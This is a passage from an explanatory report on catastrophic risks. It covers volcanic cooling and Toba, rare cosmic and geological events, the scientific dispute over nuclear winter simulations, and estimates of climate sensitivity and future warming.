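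The sulphur an eruption releases is a better guide than its mass to how much it cools the climate. Toba threw out more than 100 times as much material as Rinjani, the Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1257, but estimates of the sulphur they released are of a similar order, in the hundreds of millions of tonnes. Cassidy and Mani therefore think a magnitude 7 eruption could sometimes cool the climate as much as a magnitude 9. They suggest a magnitude 7 could cause a global famine, but give no threshold for the collapse of civilisation. In his 2022 survey of natural risks, Baum found that nobody had studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause such a collapse. Volcanologists doubt that any single explosive eruption could cause human extinction.

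### How sulphate cools the surface

Most of the ash from an eruption falls within days. The longer cooling comes from sulphur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, and turns into tiny sulphate droplets. No rain falls at that height to wash them out, so they can stay for months or years. The droplets reflect sunlight but also trap heat leaving the Earth, according to State of the Planet (2024), a Columbia University news site. The surface cools when they reflect more energy than they trap.

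The balance depends on the size of the droplets. Small droplets block more sunlight for a given mass of sulphur and stay in the air longer than big ones. A very large eruption releases so much sulphur that the droplets collide and merge into bigger ones, so ten times as much sulphur causes much less than ten times as much cooling.

Ice cores give some idea of how much sulphur an ancient eruption released, but they do not show how large the resulting droplets were. McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Volcanic Eruptions May Not Cause Catastrophic Cooling*, conclude that simulations of super-eruptions are unreliable for this reason. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do climate models support claims of volcanic global catastrophes?*, found that current models also disagree widely about the cooling after large historical eruptions, which were smaller than super-eruptions, and consistently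 produce more cooling than tree rings imply.

### Did Toba nearly wipe out humanity?

Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago and was probably the largest eruption that humans have lived through. In the 1990s some researchers proposed that it had caused a volcanic winter and killed all but a small remnant of the human population, which would explain signs of a past population bottleneck. High estimates of the cooling supported the idea. *Supervolcanic eruption* (Sparks, 2023) reports an expert estimate of 3–5 °C of cooling for several years, and one climate simulation produced 8–17 °C.

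There is some archaeological support for a regional population crash. *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) describes a gap in human occupation of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after, and proposes Toba as a possible key factor. But the gap starts about 6,000 years before the eruption and lasts 20,000 years, so it is weak evidence for the effect of a few cold years. The region may simply have become too harsh to live in.

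Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people also lived in northern India both before and after the Toba eruption. India is much closer to Toba than Africa is, and thick ash fell on parts of it.

The most detailed climate evidence comes from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) studied mud that settled there in yearly layers. The rainy seasons leave a dark layer. In the cool dry season, the lake water mixes more deeply and feeds a bloom of algae, whose shells form a light layer. Just above a thin band of Toba ash, they found one thick light layer and then a return to thinner ones, so the region was unusually cool and dry for less than two years.

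They put the cooling at about 0.5 °C, and certainly less than 1 °C. Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and disturbed the layers, and the disturbance after Toba was only about a quarter of the range they observed over 450 years. The estimate assumes that the lake's chemistry changed roughly in proportion to temperature, and it covers one place near the equator. The ash fell during the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of the sulphate north, so cooling may have been greater in Europe and Asia.

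Recent estimates also put Toba's sulphur at about 200 million tonnes, much less than the 850 million to a billion tonnes used in some earlier simulations. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* (2023) attributes the main phase to about six eruptions over some 10,000 years, which would have spread out the release of sulphur.

This evidence makes a worldwide human population crash after Toba unlikely, though people may have died out in some regions. That is reassuring about the chance that an eruption could kill everyone, but less so about famine, because the people who survived Toba were foragers who did not depend on a harvest.

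### Flood basalts, stellar explosions and pandemics

A flood basalt is an outpouring of lava that can last hundreds of thousands of years. These eruptions probably played a large part in three of the five great mass extinctions. Unlike explosive eruptions, they do most of their climate damage by releasing carbon dioxide, which warms the planet. They happen about once every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance that one begins this century is roughly 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000. Because they last so long, the start of one would not mean that human extinction was imminent.

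A supernova is the explosion of a star, and a gamma-ray burst is a narrow, intense beam of radiation from certain stellar explosions or collisions. Either could destroy much of the ozone layer if it happened close enough to Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that such events happen near enough to matter about once every 250 to 500 million years. Baum cites a similar rate of 3 in a billion a year. The distance and direction of the explosion matter more than its size.

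Pandemics are far more common. Baum reports an estimated 1.6% annual chance of a pandemic that kills at least 0.1% of the world's population, which implies about an 80% chance of at least one in a century. Deaths from COVID-19 probably passed this threshold, and the influenza of 1918 killed 1–5% of humanity. Epidemics after European contact may have killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but those populations had no previous exposure to the diseases. The frequency of natural pandemics that could destroy civilisation is unknown.

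### Comparing the rates

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century | What it might threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that kills 0.1% of people | 60 | 4 in 5 | Millions of lives |
| Eruption of magnitude 7 or more | 625 to 2,700 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 27 | Harvests in many countries |
| Eruption of magnitude 8 or more | 5,200 to 48,000 | 1 in 50 to 1 in 480 | Possibly civilisation |
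| Asteroid over 140 m | 11,000 to 25,000 | 1 in 110 to 1 in 250 | A region, or more on Baum's view |
| Eruption the size of Toba | 60,000 to 6 million | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | Possibly civilisation |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 on average, 1 in 120,000 after surveys | Possibly civilisation |
| Flood basalt | 20 to 30 million | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000 | Possibly the species |
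| Asteroid over 10 km | 100 million | 1 in a million | Possibly the species |
| Nearby stellar explosion | 250 to 500 million | 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 5 million | Possibly the species |

Even if each of the last three events always killed everyone, their combined chance would be about 1 in 200,000 a century. That is less than a twentieth of the tightest upper bound from the survival record, 1 in 8,700, so the two kinds of evidence are consistent.

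We can learn very little about the risk of civilisation collapsing from the rates alone. No eruption of magnitude 8 has happened since farming began, but at Rougier's rate the chance of a 10,000-year gap is about 55%, so the gap is no sign that farming societies can cope with such eruptions. Rougier explained in an article by the University of Bristol's Cabot Institute that an eruption of this size is not overdue either. The lack of an impact by an asteroid over 1 kilometre since farming began is likewise no sign that these societies could cope with one, since the chance of such an impact in any 10,000 years is below 2%.

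Tambora, which erupted in 1815, is one of the few large eruptions to have hit a farming world. The Conversation's *Armageddon and its aftermath* reports that the eruption was 100 times smaller than Toba, yet global temperature fell by about 0.7 °C and crops failed disastrously. But the world then had about a billion people and traded much less food than it does today. Trade could now move grain to places where harvests failed, or the shortage could spread to countries that rely on imports if exporters kept their grain at home.

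The effects of a given eruption may also have changed. Cassidy and Mani cite studies in which global warming strengthens the cooling from large tropical eruptions, by up to 60% in one study. Location also matters more than it used to. Baum cites research identifying seven places where even a moderate eruption could disrupt the world economy. They include Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors, and the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route.

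The frequency of solar storms is fairly well known, but their effect on a modern economy is mostly conjecture. A storm as strong as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 happens about once every 100 to 500 years. Much stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994, when there were no power grids to damage.

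## Simulations of the cooling that would follow a nuclear war

Only two cities have ever suffered a nuclear attack, and one or two burning cities produce too little smoke to change the climate noticeably. The evidence on nuclear winter therefore comes mostly from computer simulations. Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth for years. They disagree mainly over how much soot a war would put there, which depends on how modern cities burn.

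### From the explosion to the stratosphere

A nuclear explosion starts fires with its flash, which ignites materials kilometres away, and with its blast wave, which breaks gas lines and causes other damage. The blast can also put out flames and bury fuel under rubble. How the fires develop depends largely on the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per square centimetre of ground.

Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm. The hot air rises in a single column and draws in wind from every side, which feeds the fire and keeps it in place. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, gives the usual criteria, drawn from the mass fires of the Second World War. The burning area must be at least about 1.3 square kilometres, with half its buildings alight at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and a wind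 below 3.6 metres per second. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms, but Nagasaki did not, probably because its terrain is uneven.

If all the fuel burns, the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is roughly the product of five numbers:

soot = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel load × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that escapes the rain

Most studies of a small nuclear war use the same scenario, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over cities. Each bomb is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb and burns 13 square kilometres, as that bomb did. With a fuel load of 16 grams per square centimetre, the hundred fires contain 208 million tonnes of fuel. If rain removes a fifth of the soot, 3% of the fuel must become soot to leave 5 Tg (5 million tonnes) in the atmosphere. With a fuel load of 1 gram per square centimetre, 48% of the fuel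 would have to become soot, which is implausible.

Rain washes soot out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere stays for years. The stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres at Hamburg's latitude but at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. The fire's own heat is probably not enough to carry smoke to the tropical stratosphere. In simulations, smoke a kilometre above a large city fire is only 20 to 30 °C warmer than the air around it, and dry smoke would need to be about 60 °C warmer to rise that far. Humid air can make up the difference, because its water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which drives the plume higher, as in a thunderstorm.

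Sunlight can then lift the soot further. Unlike volcanic sulphate, which mostly reflects sunlight, soot absorbs it and warms the surrounding air, which rises and takes the soot along. This process, called self-lofting, can carry soot into the stratosphere even if the fire leaves it a few kilometres short. In the simulations in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014), the soot started between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, and 60–70% of it reached the stratosphere within the first couple of weeks.

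### Cold, drought and ozone loss

The e-folding time of soot is the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37% of its initial value. Mills and colleagues calculated 8.7 years for stratospheric soot, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in previous studies. At the rate they calculated, about 10% would still be in the air after 20 years.

Land cools within weeks of losing sunlight. The ocean cools more slowly but also takes much longer to warm up again, so it can keep the surface cold after most of the soot has gone. Sea ice spreads and reflects more of the remaining sunlight. Rainfall drops because a cooler surface evaporates less water and because warm, sooty air above cool air suppresses the rising currents that form clouds.

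The soot would also damage the ozone layer. In simulations by Mills and colleagues, it heated the air 50 to 60 kilometres up by more than 80 °C, which speeds up the chemical reactions that destroy ozone. They calculated ozone losses of 20–50% over populated areas after a war that produced only 5 Tg of soot. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions would destroy more ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine.

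### From the 1980s to the modern simulations

The idea of nuclear winter grew out of research on the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. Brian Toon, one of the five scientists who wrote the first major paper on nuclear winter in 1983, said in Conn's *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016) that the asteroid discovery made his group rethink what dust and smoke could do. The American and Soviet models of the time were crude. One American model simulated only 20 days and left out the ocean and the upper atmosphere. Starley Thompson and Steve Schneider concluded from a short simulation that the result would be more like autumn than winter, and Toon still dismisses their paper.

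The physicist Edward Teller argued that there were too many unknowns to say how a nuclear war would change the climate. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the large studies of the 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general conclusion. Interest faded when the Cold War ended.

Research on this cooling revived in the mid-2000s, after a reporter asked Toon what a nuclear war over Kashmir would do to the rest of the world. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 5 Tg of soot. Robock told Conn that the average global temperature fell by about 1.5 °C, with larger drops inside the continents, and stayed low for a decade or more. He did not call this a nuclear winter, because summers stayed above freezing, but it would be colder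 than the Little Ice Age. Mills and colleagues later found the lowest average temperatures in 1,000 years and a growing season up to 40 days shorter in years two to five.

In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 Tg of soot. Their model extended 80 kilometres up, so it could follow the soot into the upper stratosphere. The simulated effects lasted longer than earlier researchers had expected. Ross notes that they found cooling at least as severe as at the coldest point of the last ice age, 18,000 years ago.

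Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, repeated the 150 Tg case with a newer model and compared it with the older one. In both models, the world cooled by more than 8 °C. In the newer one, soot particles could clump together and so fall sooner, but this did not reduce the effect on the climate. In an earlier presentation, Coupe and colleagues (2018) reported that summer temperatures in the farming regions of the continental interiors would stay below freezing.

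The 150 Tg figure is an input to these simulations, not a result. American and Russian arsenals have shrunk greatly since the 1980s, but Robock argues that a war would still produce as much smoke, because each side had many more bombs than targets then and still has enough to hit every target once. His argument assumes that both countries would still aim for the same cities and burn them. A 1990 review of nuclear winter research, which Toon co-wrote, estimated that a full-scale war would produce 20 to 290 Tg of soot.

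### A weaker response in a Canadian model

Few scientists have simulated soot injections between 5 and 150 Tg. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated injections of 12 to 24 Tg over the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before.

| Soot | War simulated | Global cooling | Duration |
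|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 small bombs | About 1.5 °C at its worst | A decade or more |
| 12 Tg | United States and Russia, limited soot | 0.4 °C in the first two months, 0.2 °C in years 6 to 15 | Close to normal by year 20 |
| 24 Tg | United States and Russia, limited soot | 0.6 °C in the first two months and again in years 6 to 15 | Close to normal by year 20 |
| 150 Tg | United States and Russia, full-scale | More than 8 °C | More than a decade |

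In the Canadian model, 24 Tg of soot cooled the world by less than half as much as 5 Tg did in Robock's model. More than two-thirds of the soot disappeared in the first year, compared with less than a third in earlier simulations. The scenario may be part of the reason, because Cheung and colleagues spread the soot over two very large countries in January, when there is little northern sunlight to lift it. The model may also have contributed, since it represents the stratosphere coarsely and leaves out the clumping of particles. It became unstable above about 40 Tg, so Cheung and colleagues could not test the 150 Tg case.

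They also found, for the first time, that 12 Tg of soot made the world about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, because soot still in the lower atmosphere sent more heat down to the ground. Rainfall still decreased. The cooling then returned and lasted for years.

Doubling the soot injection from 12 to 24 Tg also more than doubled the peak amount above about 15 kilometres, from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg, because denser soot lifts itself better. Average cooling in years 6 to 15 more than tripled.

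The Canadian model represents the stratosphere coarsely, so its figures deserve less weight for soot that lasts many years. But its results are still a reason for caution about the earlier agreement, because Mills, Coupe and the Los Alamos scientists who dispute the 5 Tg figure all used versions of one American climate model.

### The Los Alamos dispute

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) questioned whether a war between India and Pakistan would put 5 Tg of soot in the upper atmosphere. They were scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Earlier researchers had estimated the amount and height of the soot from past fires. Reisner and colleagues instead simulated the fireball and the fire, then used the resulting smoke as input to a climate model.

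Their simulated fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than 5 Tg, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon washed it out. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years. They concluded that significant global cooling after such a war was highly unlikely.

Reisner and colleagues also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills had used, and the cooling was similar to that in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore disagree about the fires and the smoke but largely agree on how high-altitude soot would affect the climate.

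| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel load (grams per square centimetre) | About 13 to 95 in the 50 main target cities | About 1 |
| Type of fire | Firestorm, as at Hiroshima | Mass fire from 400,000 ignition points |
| Height of the soot | Set at 9 to 13.5 km, from past fires | Simulated, mostly below 12 km |
| Air | Height chosen to include lift from moisture | Dry and stable |
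| Early loss to rain | 20%, before the simulation starts | 78% of the soot below 9 km, in two months |

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published objections in 2019, and Reisner's group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). Hess describes both positions.

Robock's group objected most strongly to the fuel load. The Los Alamos scientists had used a suburb of Atlanta, because they had good data for it and did not want to name a foreign city as a target. The suburb's fuel load was less than a quarter of the minimum for a firestorm, and less than a tenth of the load in any of the 100 target areas.

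The Los Alamos scientists then simulated the fire again with more fuel. The soot only doubled at 4 grams per square centimetre and increased only about sixfold at 72 grams, because the fire used up the oxygen faster than the wind could replace it. They had also counted all the burned fuel as soot, which they thought overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, and dividing by 10 to 100 leaves 0.2 to 2 Tg, well short of 5 Tg even if all of it rose.

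This is a strong reply, but the correction comes from measurements of burning vegetation. Fires short of oxygen tend to produce blacker smoke, so the shortage that limits a city fire could also make it sootier. If 1% to 10% of the fuel in the earlier example became soot, 1.7 to 17 Tg would escape the rain at 16 grams per square centimetre, and 0.1 to 1 Tg at 1 gram.

The second disagreement is about whether a firestorm would form. Reisner's group accept that they did not simulate one, but argue that it is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They expect the blast to knock many of these buildings down and the rubble to smoulder instead of feeding a single large fire. In later Los Alamos simulations, a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago did not start a firestorm. Robock's group reply that the cities contain more than enough fuel. The evidence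 from Hiroshima is inconclusive because its buildings were mostly wood, and there are no good data on how rubble burns.

The Los Alamos case is weaker on moisture. Reisner and colleagues used dry air, which leaves out the extra heat that lifts a thunderstorm. They agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research, but pointed out that a wetter plume would also rain out more soot. When others repeated the simulation with relative humidity above about 50%, the smoke rose to about 12 kilometres instead of 5. The dry simulation is therefore a poor guide to the height of the smoke, but the humid one did not let the soot rain out, so it cannot show how much would reach that height.

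Robock's group also objected that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, when the fires at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. The Los Alamos scientists answered that paper and other thin fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high, while furniture and other thick fuels smoulder afterwards. That is plausible for the fire they simulated but may not hold for a firestorm, which keeps drawing in fresh air.

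### The Livermore simulations and the evidence from wildfires

Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, simulated the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, using one model for the smoke plumes and another for the climate. With 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams, and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere. ZME Science reported that the simulated world then cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C.

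The effect on sunlight lasted about 4 years, however, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Wagman and colleagues also tested the effect of moisture and found that, without the heat from condensation, the smoke settled at about 8 kilometres instead of 15. Their work partly supports both sides, since Los Alamos is probably right about a suburb and Robock's group is probably right about the cooling that would follow a hundred firestorms. But they assumed that every bomb would start a firestorm and that the fires would emit 5 Tg, so their results cannot show whether either assumption is likely to hold.

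Large wildfires provide a partial test of how smoke rises. In 2017, fires in British Columbia sent smoke into the stratosphere, where instruments tracked it for more than eight months. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached up to 16 kilometres. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, attributes that height to heat and moisture from the fires and to the smoke's absorption of sunlight, which lifts it further.

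The lack of cooling after wildfires is poor evidence of how much a hundred burning cities would cool the climate. Cheung and colleagues cite an estimate that the Australian fires put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, only 2.5% of it black carbon, the light-absorbing part of soot. That is about 0.02 Tg, less than a two-hundredth of the 5 Tg case. Reisner and colleagues cite forest fires to support their view that a small war would not cool the world much, but a forest has much less fuel per square metre than a dense city, and its smoke is paler.

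Ross thinks the scientists' employers explain much of the dispute. University scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while weapons laboratories have mostly played it down. Ross says the laboratories benefit from doubt about the cooling, because a country would have less use for a first strike if it knew the attack would starve its own people. He also criticises Los Alamos for not working with the university groups.

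A researcher's interest in a result is a reason to check the work, but it does not show that the work is wrong. The pattern also has exceptions. Livermore scientists found substantial cooling when the fuel was dense. Cheung and colleagues found only modest cooling in a study funded by the Future of Life Institute, which gave Toon an award for his work on nuclear risk.

### The National Academies report

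In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review of the subject. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), divides the question into six steps: the use of the weapons, the fires, the rise and spread of the smoke, and the effects on climate, ecosystems and society. The committee considered classified work on how much soot fires produce but left out radioactive fallout.

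It proposed four scenarios for future research:

- 2,000 warheads in a large war between major nuclear powers
- 400 warheads in a moderate one
- 150 warheads between regional powers
- a single detonation

The committee thought that a country would probably use about half of its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others. It also criticised earlier studies that assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, and asked for scenarios with a realistic mix of targets inside and outside cities. A warhead that hits a missile silo in open country burns much less fuel than one that hits a city centre, so two wars with the same number of warheads could produce very different amounts of soot.

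The committee did no modelling and did not estimate the cooling or the deaths for any of the four scenarios. It explained that each step adds uncertainty to the total. If the best estimate in each of four steps could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the final answer is typically uncertain by a factor of about 9. If the errors are all in the same direction, the factor is 81.

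The committee judged that scientists simulate the climate fairly well but understand fires, emissions and human behaviour much less well. It found that nobody had mapped the fuel in cities well and that estimates of how much soot burning cities would emit were highly uncertain. It called for groups to run different models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Ross calls the report comprehensive but circumspect, and notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which side's studies were more credible.

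The committee's caution is fair for a prediction about a specific war, but anyone comparing the risk with others still has to use some number. Leaving nuclear winter out of the sum because of the committee's refusal effectively gives it a cost of zero, which none of the evidence supports.

### Work since the report

Toon thinks new measurements could narrow the uncertainty. According to the notice for his October lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), satellites can now measure the type and volume of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel. Smoke from burning buildings has not been measured, and measuring it would show how much of it is soot. No federal agency has set up a research programme.

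A 2026 paper by Cheryl Harrison and others, listed by Rutgers University, makes the output of their nuclear war simulations easier for other researchers to use, including those who study harvests and fisheries. The output still depends on how much soot the scientists assume.

The United Nations has also appointed a scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the panel, and that the United States abstained. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (November 2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work on arms control, describes the panel's work as part of a current effort to update the assessment. The panel can compare the competing studies, but without new data on how cities burn,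 it is unlikely to settle the dispute between Los Alamos and Robock's group.

### What simulations can add to the cost calculation

For nuclear winter, the cost formula is:

expected cost = chance of war × sum of (chance of each soot level, given war × loss at that level)

Simulations are most useful for estimating the loss. For each soot level, they project temperature, sunlight and rainfall by region and year, which other researchers can use to estimate harvests. The direction of these results is fairly reliable, and two models give similar cooling for 150 Tg of soot. At lower soot levels, the figures still vary a lot between models, as the Canadian results show.

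Simulations do not estimate the chance of war, and so far they provide only weak evidence about how likely each soot level is. Someone has to judge how likely it is that cities would burn in firestorms. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses this judgment as a probability distribution that its author calls "inevitably highly subjective".

Using an average amount of soot to avoid the problem would be a mistake. Suppose a war has a 90% chance of producing 5 Tg of soot and a 10% chance of producing 150 Tg. The average is 19.5 Tg, for which the Canadian model gives cooling of well under 1 °C. This leaves out the 1 in 10 chance of cooling by more than 8 °C, which would account for nearly all of any extinction risk.

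If concrete cities do not burn in firestorms, any nuclear war, whether between India and Pakistan or between the United States and Russia, would produce less soot than Robock's group expects. An analyst could work out the cost on each view and weight each result by its probability. If nuclear winter would do little harm on the Los Alamos view, someone who gives that view a 50% chance should halve the cost that follows from Robock's. Someone who gives it a 90% chance should divide the cost by ten, and the result would still be large if the loss includes future generations.

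## How much warming is possible, from climate models and past climates

Global warming had reached about 1.4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by September 2026, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) no longer sees a realistic way to stay below 1.5 °C, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Staying below it would mean emitting at most 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) from 2026 onwards, and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

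How much the Earth warms will depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much of it stays in the air, how strongly the climate responds, and whether warming triggers changes that cause more warming.

### From carbon dioxide to temperature

Each doubling of CO2 in the air traps about the same amount of extra heat, so warming depends on the number of doublings:

warming = S × log2(C/C0)

Here C is the concentration of CO2, C0 is the pre-industrial concentration of 280 parts per million (ppm), and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from each doubling of CO2.

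If CO2 reaches 700 ppm and stays there, it will be 2.5 times the pre-industrial level, or 1.32 doublings. With a sensitivity of 3 °C per doubling, the world would eventually warm by 1.32 × 3, or about 4 °C. The table gives the result for other values.

| CO2 (ppm) | Doublings | S = 2 °C | S = 2.5 °C | S = 3 °C | S = 4 °C | S = 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 (recent level) | 0.58 | 1.2 °C | 1.5 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.3 °C | 2.9 °C |
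| 560 | 1 | 2.0 °C | 2.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 4.0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| 700 | 1.32 | 2.6 °C | 3.3 °C | 4.0 °C | 5.3 °C | 6.6 °C |
| 1,300 | 2.22 | 4.4 °C | 5.5 °C | 6.6 °C | 8.9 °C | 11.1 °C |

Because the two factors multiply, an extra degree of sensitivity adds 0.6 °C of warming at 420 ppm but 2.2 °C at 1,300 ppm.

The formula gives the eventual warming from CO2 alone. The temperature in a given year is usually lower because the oceans take centuries to warm fully. Air pollution particles also offset some of the warming, as *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains, while methane and other greenhouse gases add to it.

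### How sensitive the climate is

From the 1970s until 2021, the usual estimate of climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, then narrowed its likely range (at least 66% probability) to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. Its very likely range (at least 90% probability) is 2 to 5 °C.

The IPCC relied heavily on a 2020 assessment by Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (2025), a critical article, gives the assessment's likely range for climate sensitivity as 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Sherwood's team combined evidence from the physics of feedbacks such as clouds and water vapour, the temperature record since the 1800s, and past climates. Members of the team explained on Skeptical Science that they first worked out which values each kind of evidence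 could exclude.

Combining the evidence helps because a value for climate sensitivity has to fit all of it. Suppose a sensitivity of 1.5 °C makes each of three independent pieces of evidence four times less probable than 3 °C does. All three together are then 64 times less probable at 1.5 °C than at 3 °C. This is how the IPCC became almost certain that sensitivity is above 1.5 °C.

The upper end is harder to pin down because sensitivity is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter, the extra heat the Earth sheds to space for each degree it warms (*Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback*, 2026). Doubling CO2 traps about 3.9 watts per square metre. If the Earth sheds 1.3 watts per degree, it has to warm by 3 °C to restore the balance. If the true figure is 0.4 watts lower, sensitivity is 4.3 °C, and if it is 0.4 watts higher, sensitivity is 2.3 °C.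 The same size of error therefore raises the estimate by 1.3 °C or lowers it by only 0.7 °C. This asymmetry is one source of the fat tail that economists worry about, in which extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the average.

Sherwood's team wrote on PreventionWeb that there was only a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity below 2.3 °C. They also thought a sensitivity above 4.5 °C was unlikely, but said its exact probability depended partly on how one interprets the evidence. Kemp puts the chance of 4.5 °C or more at 18%, which looks too high given the IPCC's ranges. If the probability outside each range is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of exceeding 4 °C is about 17% and the chance of exceeding 5 °C is about 5%, which implies roughly 10% for 4.5 °C.

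At 700 ppm, a sensitivity of 4.5 °C gives 6 °C of warming, so the chance of eventually passing 6 °C is also about 10%. Kemp quotes the same figure from the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman but applies it to the end of this century, whereas they were estimating eventual warming, which would take much longer.

### Have newer studies changed the estimate?

Recent studies disagree, though most put sensitivity between about 3 and 4 °C. The blogger Dean Rovang compares several of them in *Climate Sensitivity*. James Hansen and colleagues (2023) estimated 4.8 °C, give or take 1.2 °C, mostly from the warming at the end of the last ice age. Cooper and colleagues (2024) also studied the ice age but estimated 2.1 to 4.1 °C. Unlike Hansen's group, they corrected for the geographical pattern of temperature change, which affects the strength of the feedbacks.

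The Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it sheds, also provides evidence. Satellites show that it grew quickly between 2001 and 2023. Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with a low sensitivity could not reproduce this growth. Bimpiri and colleagues (2026) found that models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 °C matched the size of the imbalance well but missed the trend. They thought natural variability or errors in the models' inputs could explain the mismatch.

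Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, used variations in past temperatures and the models' response to CO2 to reach a central estimate of 3.0 °C. *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* (2026) suggests a higher value. The newer work gives some reason to doubt the low end of the IPCC's range, but not enough to move the best estimate far from 3 °C.

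The temperature record alone is unlikely to determine climate sensitivity soon. Rovang plots simulations by Rockström and colleagues (2026) that use the same emissions but sensitivities of 3 and 4 °C. Their temperatures differ by less than 0.01 °C in 2000 and by 0.18 °C in 2025. By 2300, warming reaches 3.1 °C in the first and 4.4 °C in the second.

### Where emissions are heading

Four estimates from autumn 2026 put warming in 2100 at between 2.6 and 2.9 °C if present policies continue. UNEP estimated 2.6 °C in September and 2.8 °C in October; Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports the October figure. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors governments' climate policies, estimates 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The group expects 2.6 °C if governments also meet their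 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1 °C if they meet their binding long-term targets as well.

The highest estimate, 2.9 °C, is from Zeke Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). He ran a simple climate model with 841 settings, which as a group match the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity and the warming observed so far. His scenarios come from a new set that climate modellers will use for the IPCC's next report.

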